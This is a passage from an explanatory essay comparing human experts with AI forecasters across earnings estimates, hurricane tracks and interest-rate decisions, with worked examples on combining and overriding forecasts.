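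The analysts knew more than their forecasts showed. In the 2022 draft, they beat the AI 44% of the time. When Cao and colleagues used another model to remove the predictable bias from the analysts' forecasts, this rose to 48%. The correction closed about 69% of the gap. It removed the optimism created by analysts' incentives to please their employers and the companies they cover, along with any honest errors that followed a pattern.

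Analysts can also use AI. Cao and colleagues found that analysts improved relative to the AI once new sources, such as satellite photos of shops' car parks, became available. The improvement was mainly at brokerages that were hiring people with AI skills. Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang, in *AI-powered Analysts*, found that brokerages that used more AI made more accurate earnings forecasts, partly because AI reduced the effects of tiredness and optimism.

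### Do weather forecasters still improve on the models?

For decades, meteorologists improved on their computer models' forecasts. In *The Signal and the Noise*, Silver cites American government figures showing that meteorologists made rain forecasts about 25% more accurate than the computer forecasts alone, and temperature forecasts about 10% more accurate. They knew where each model tended to go wrong, and they understood the physics well enough to notice when a result looked impossible. These figures predate AI weather models.

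Forecasters who understand physics should have an advantage with hurricanes, because the most dangerous ones are rare and give AI models few examples to learn from. James Franklin, a former branch chief at America's National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models contain no physics and instead find subtle patterns in past storms. The 2025 Atlantic season was a hard test for this method, with three hurricanes in the strongest class, Category 5, the second-highest number on record (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*).

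In its first season, a Google DeepMind model still predicted the storms' tracks more accurately than the Center's official forecast, which came second. The model also beat the official forecast of storms' strength at most time ranges, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). But the Center's track forecasts were better than their 2020–2024 average at every range, according to CIRA's *New Publication*.

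Human forecasters did especially well on Melissa, the Category 5 hurricane that hit Jamaica. The track they predicted four days before landfall was only 11 nautical miles off, and their average five-day error was about half the recent norm. But NOAA rates the DeepMind model as equal or slightly better on that storm.

The DeepMind model stayed ahead in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that up to early September the model had beaten the official track forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific basins. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how, in October, most conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One season contains few storms, and forecasts for the same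 storm tend to have similar errors, but a lead in two seasons is harder to attribute to luck than a lead in one.

The Center began using the DeepMind model as guidance during the 2025 season, so the official forecast is not purely human. The forecasters could see the model's forecast and still did slightly worse, possibly because they gave the other models too much weight. Suppose the best model has a typical error of 50 miles and another has one of 70. If their errors are unrelated, a track halfway between them has a typical error of about 43 miles, which beats both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the halfway track has a typical error of about 59 miles, and forecasters would do better to follow the best model alone.

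Spreading the weight across models was reasonable in 2025, when nobody could be sure that a new model would be the best, but that is less true now. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) points to large differences among the AI models, so forecasters still have to decide which models to trust. But tracking each model's accuracy can settle much of that question, and a formula can do that too.

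### When there are few past cases

A table needs enough similar cases to give a reliable rate. If the true rate is p and the table has n cases, the error in its estimate adds

p(1 − p) ÷ n

to the expected Brier score on average. With a true rate of 30%, that is 0.042 for a table of five cases and 0.002 for one of a hundred. An expert whose forecasts are typically ten percentage points off adds 0.01. She should therefore beat any table with fewer than 21 cases and lose to a larger one.

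The Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. It compared the system with market prices and superforecasters on decisions from November 2024 onwards, and restricted the AI's information so that the outcomes couldn't leak to it. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market but no better. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet tell where the market was wrong.

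Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, says that they have consistently beaten the market on rate decisions. Its main example is the September 2025 rate cut. The superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was briefly below 90%. But if the market's probability was 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by only 0.0064, and one outcome can't show whose probability was better.

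The company's other example is from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and markets bet that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. This is better evidence of independent judgement, but the company chose the example after seeing the result. The Federal Reserve schedules only eight rate decisions a year, so even with a complete record, it would take a long time to tell skill from luck.

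Past cases can also mislead both people and machines. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical puzzles, by the end of the year. An AI solution to one of them appeared in September.

### Conditional and long-range questions

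Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they do something, which is a conditional question. Another example is how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed to misunderstand the questions.

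The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how likely a crash would be if the Democrats won. They wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. One way to misunderstand such a question is to give the chance that both events happen. If the Democrats have a 40% chance of winning, and a crash would then have a 10% chance, the right answer is 10%, but the chance of both is 4%.

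Conditional forecasts are hard to score because they count only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, only about 100 of 1,000 questions will be usable. And if the Democrats win, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had lost. To get around this, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see the effect of that decision. A system that predicts the game well may still do badly on real economies, but the results could at least show whether it finds conditional questions harder than ordinary ones.

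AI forecasters have no track record on long-range questions. Backtests can't reliably provide one because information about the outcomes can leak to the model, and a ten-year forecast made in 2026 can't be scored until 2036.

Human experts have a mixed record on long-range forecasts. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. An expert's good short-term record on one subject is therefore weak evidence that the expert can forecast another subject 25 years ahead.

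### Can a person and a machine do better together?

In a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The analysis included 106 experiments, covering many kinds of task besides forecasting. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

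In a trial from the same year, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. People whose model offered forecasts were about a quarter more accurate than people with a weaker model that didn't. Even a version that the researchers had told to be overconfident and ignore base rates helped. The trial compared these groups with each other, so it shows that an assistant can improve people's forecasts, but not that the people improved on the best AI forecast available.

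The results are more encouraging when a formula combines the human and machine forecasts. Cao and colleagues gave the analysts' forecasts to their AI as an extra input, and the combination beat the AI alone in 54.8% of cases, according to Alpha Architect's account of the published version. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. This fits Meehl's distinction between gathering evidence and combining it, since the analysts supplied information and the model weighted it.

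Rohan Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah proposed a way to find cases where an expert can improve an algorithm's predictions. They group cases that the algorithm cannot distinguish, then check whether the expert's judgements within each group are related to the outcomes. If they are, the expert must be using information that the algorithm did not use. In a test on chest X-rays, human judgement could improve the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients, even though the algorithm often did better overall.

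Suppose a machine gives 100 patients the same 30% risk of a relapse. A doctor gives half of them 55% and the other half 5%:

| Group | Machine | Doctor | Relapsed | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patients | 30% | 55% | 20 (40%) | 40% |
| 50 patients | 30% | 5% | 10 (20%) | 20% |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.2225 | | 0.200 |

The doctor's forecasts are worse than the machine's because they are too extreme, but they contain information about who will relapse. Moving the machine's forecast 40% of the way towards the doctor's gives a better score than either forecast alone.

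Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the general formula for the best distance to move. If m is the existing forecast, h is the new one and y is the outcome (1 or 0), it is

average of (h − m)(y − m) ÷ average of (h − m)²

In the example, the doctor's forecast is always 25 points from the machine's, and the outcomes are on average 10 points from the machine's forecast in the same direction, so the answer is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. If the disagreements were unrelated to the machine's errors, the answer would be zero.

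Tiwari and colleagues tested whether language models could improve existing forecasts, mostly from markets and crowds, that were more accurate than the models' own. On 4,974 questions, the existing forecasts had a Brier score of 0.076 (lower is better), against 0.095 for the best of four models working without search. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones lowered the score to 0.073. These were backtests, so leaked information about the outcomes may have helped the models. A smaller test on newer questions showed a similar gain, but it could have been due to chance.

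The models added most on questions with few participants. In the quarter of questions with the fewest participants, the formula moved the existing forecast about 20% of the way towards the models' forecast, compared with only 3% in the quarter with the most. When the models could see the existing forecast before answering, the benefit of combining the two fell by about half. People who see a machine's forecast before making their own may likewise contribute less independent information.

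### When to let a person override the machine

With no track record to go on, an override is easiest to justify when the person can name a specific fact that the machine lacked and that would clearly change the outcome, such as a factory fire or a cancelled order. A feeling that the number looks low is not enough. The planners' record suggests that small changes and hopeful ones deserve extra scrutiny.

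After that, the organisation should track whether the person or the machine is more accurate when they disagree. The person writes down a forecast and a reason before seeing the machine's forecast, and someone groups the disagreements by type of reason. Overrides for a given type of reason are worth allowing if the outcomes in that group fall closer to the person's forecasts than to the machine's. If the person's forecasts contain some information but overshoot, a formula like the one above can give them partial weight.

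Large overrides are easier to check than small ones. Suppose an expert raises automated forecasts from 20% to 60%, and 60% is right. After 25 overrides, there is about a 3% chance that ten or fewer of the events will have happened, which would wrongly suggest that she was adding nothing. If she raises them from 20% to 24%, and 24% is right, an equally reliable check takes about 1,600 overrides. When she is right, the large change improves the expected Brier score by 0.16 and the small one by only 0.0016, so small overrides are rarely worth her time.

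Sometimes a person can give the machine the missing fact instead of overriding it. The spare-parts merchants raised profits by changing the inputs to the ordering software and letting it calculate the orders. A language model's user can tell it about the broken leg and ask for a new forecast, but a parole table has no place to enter such a fact.
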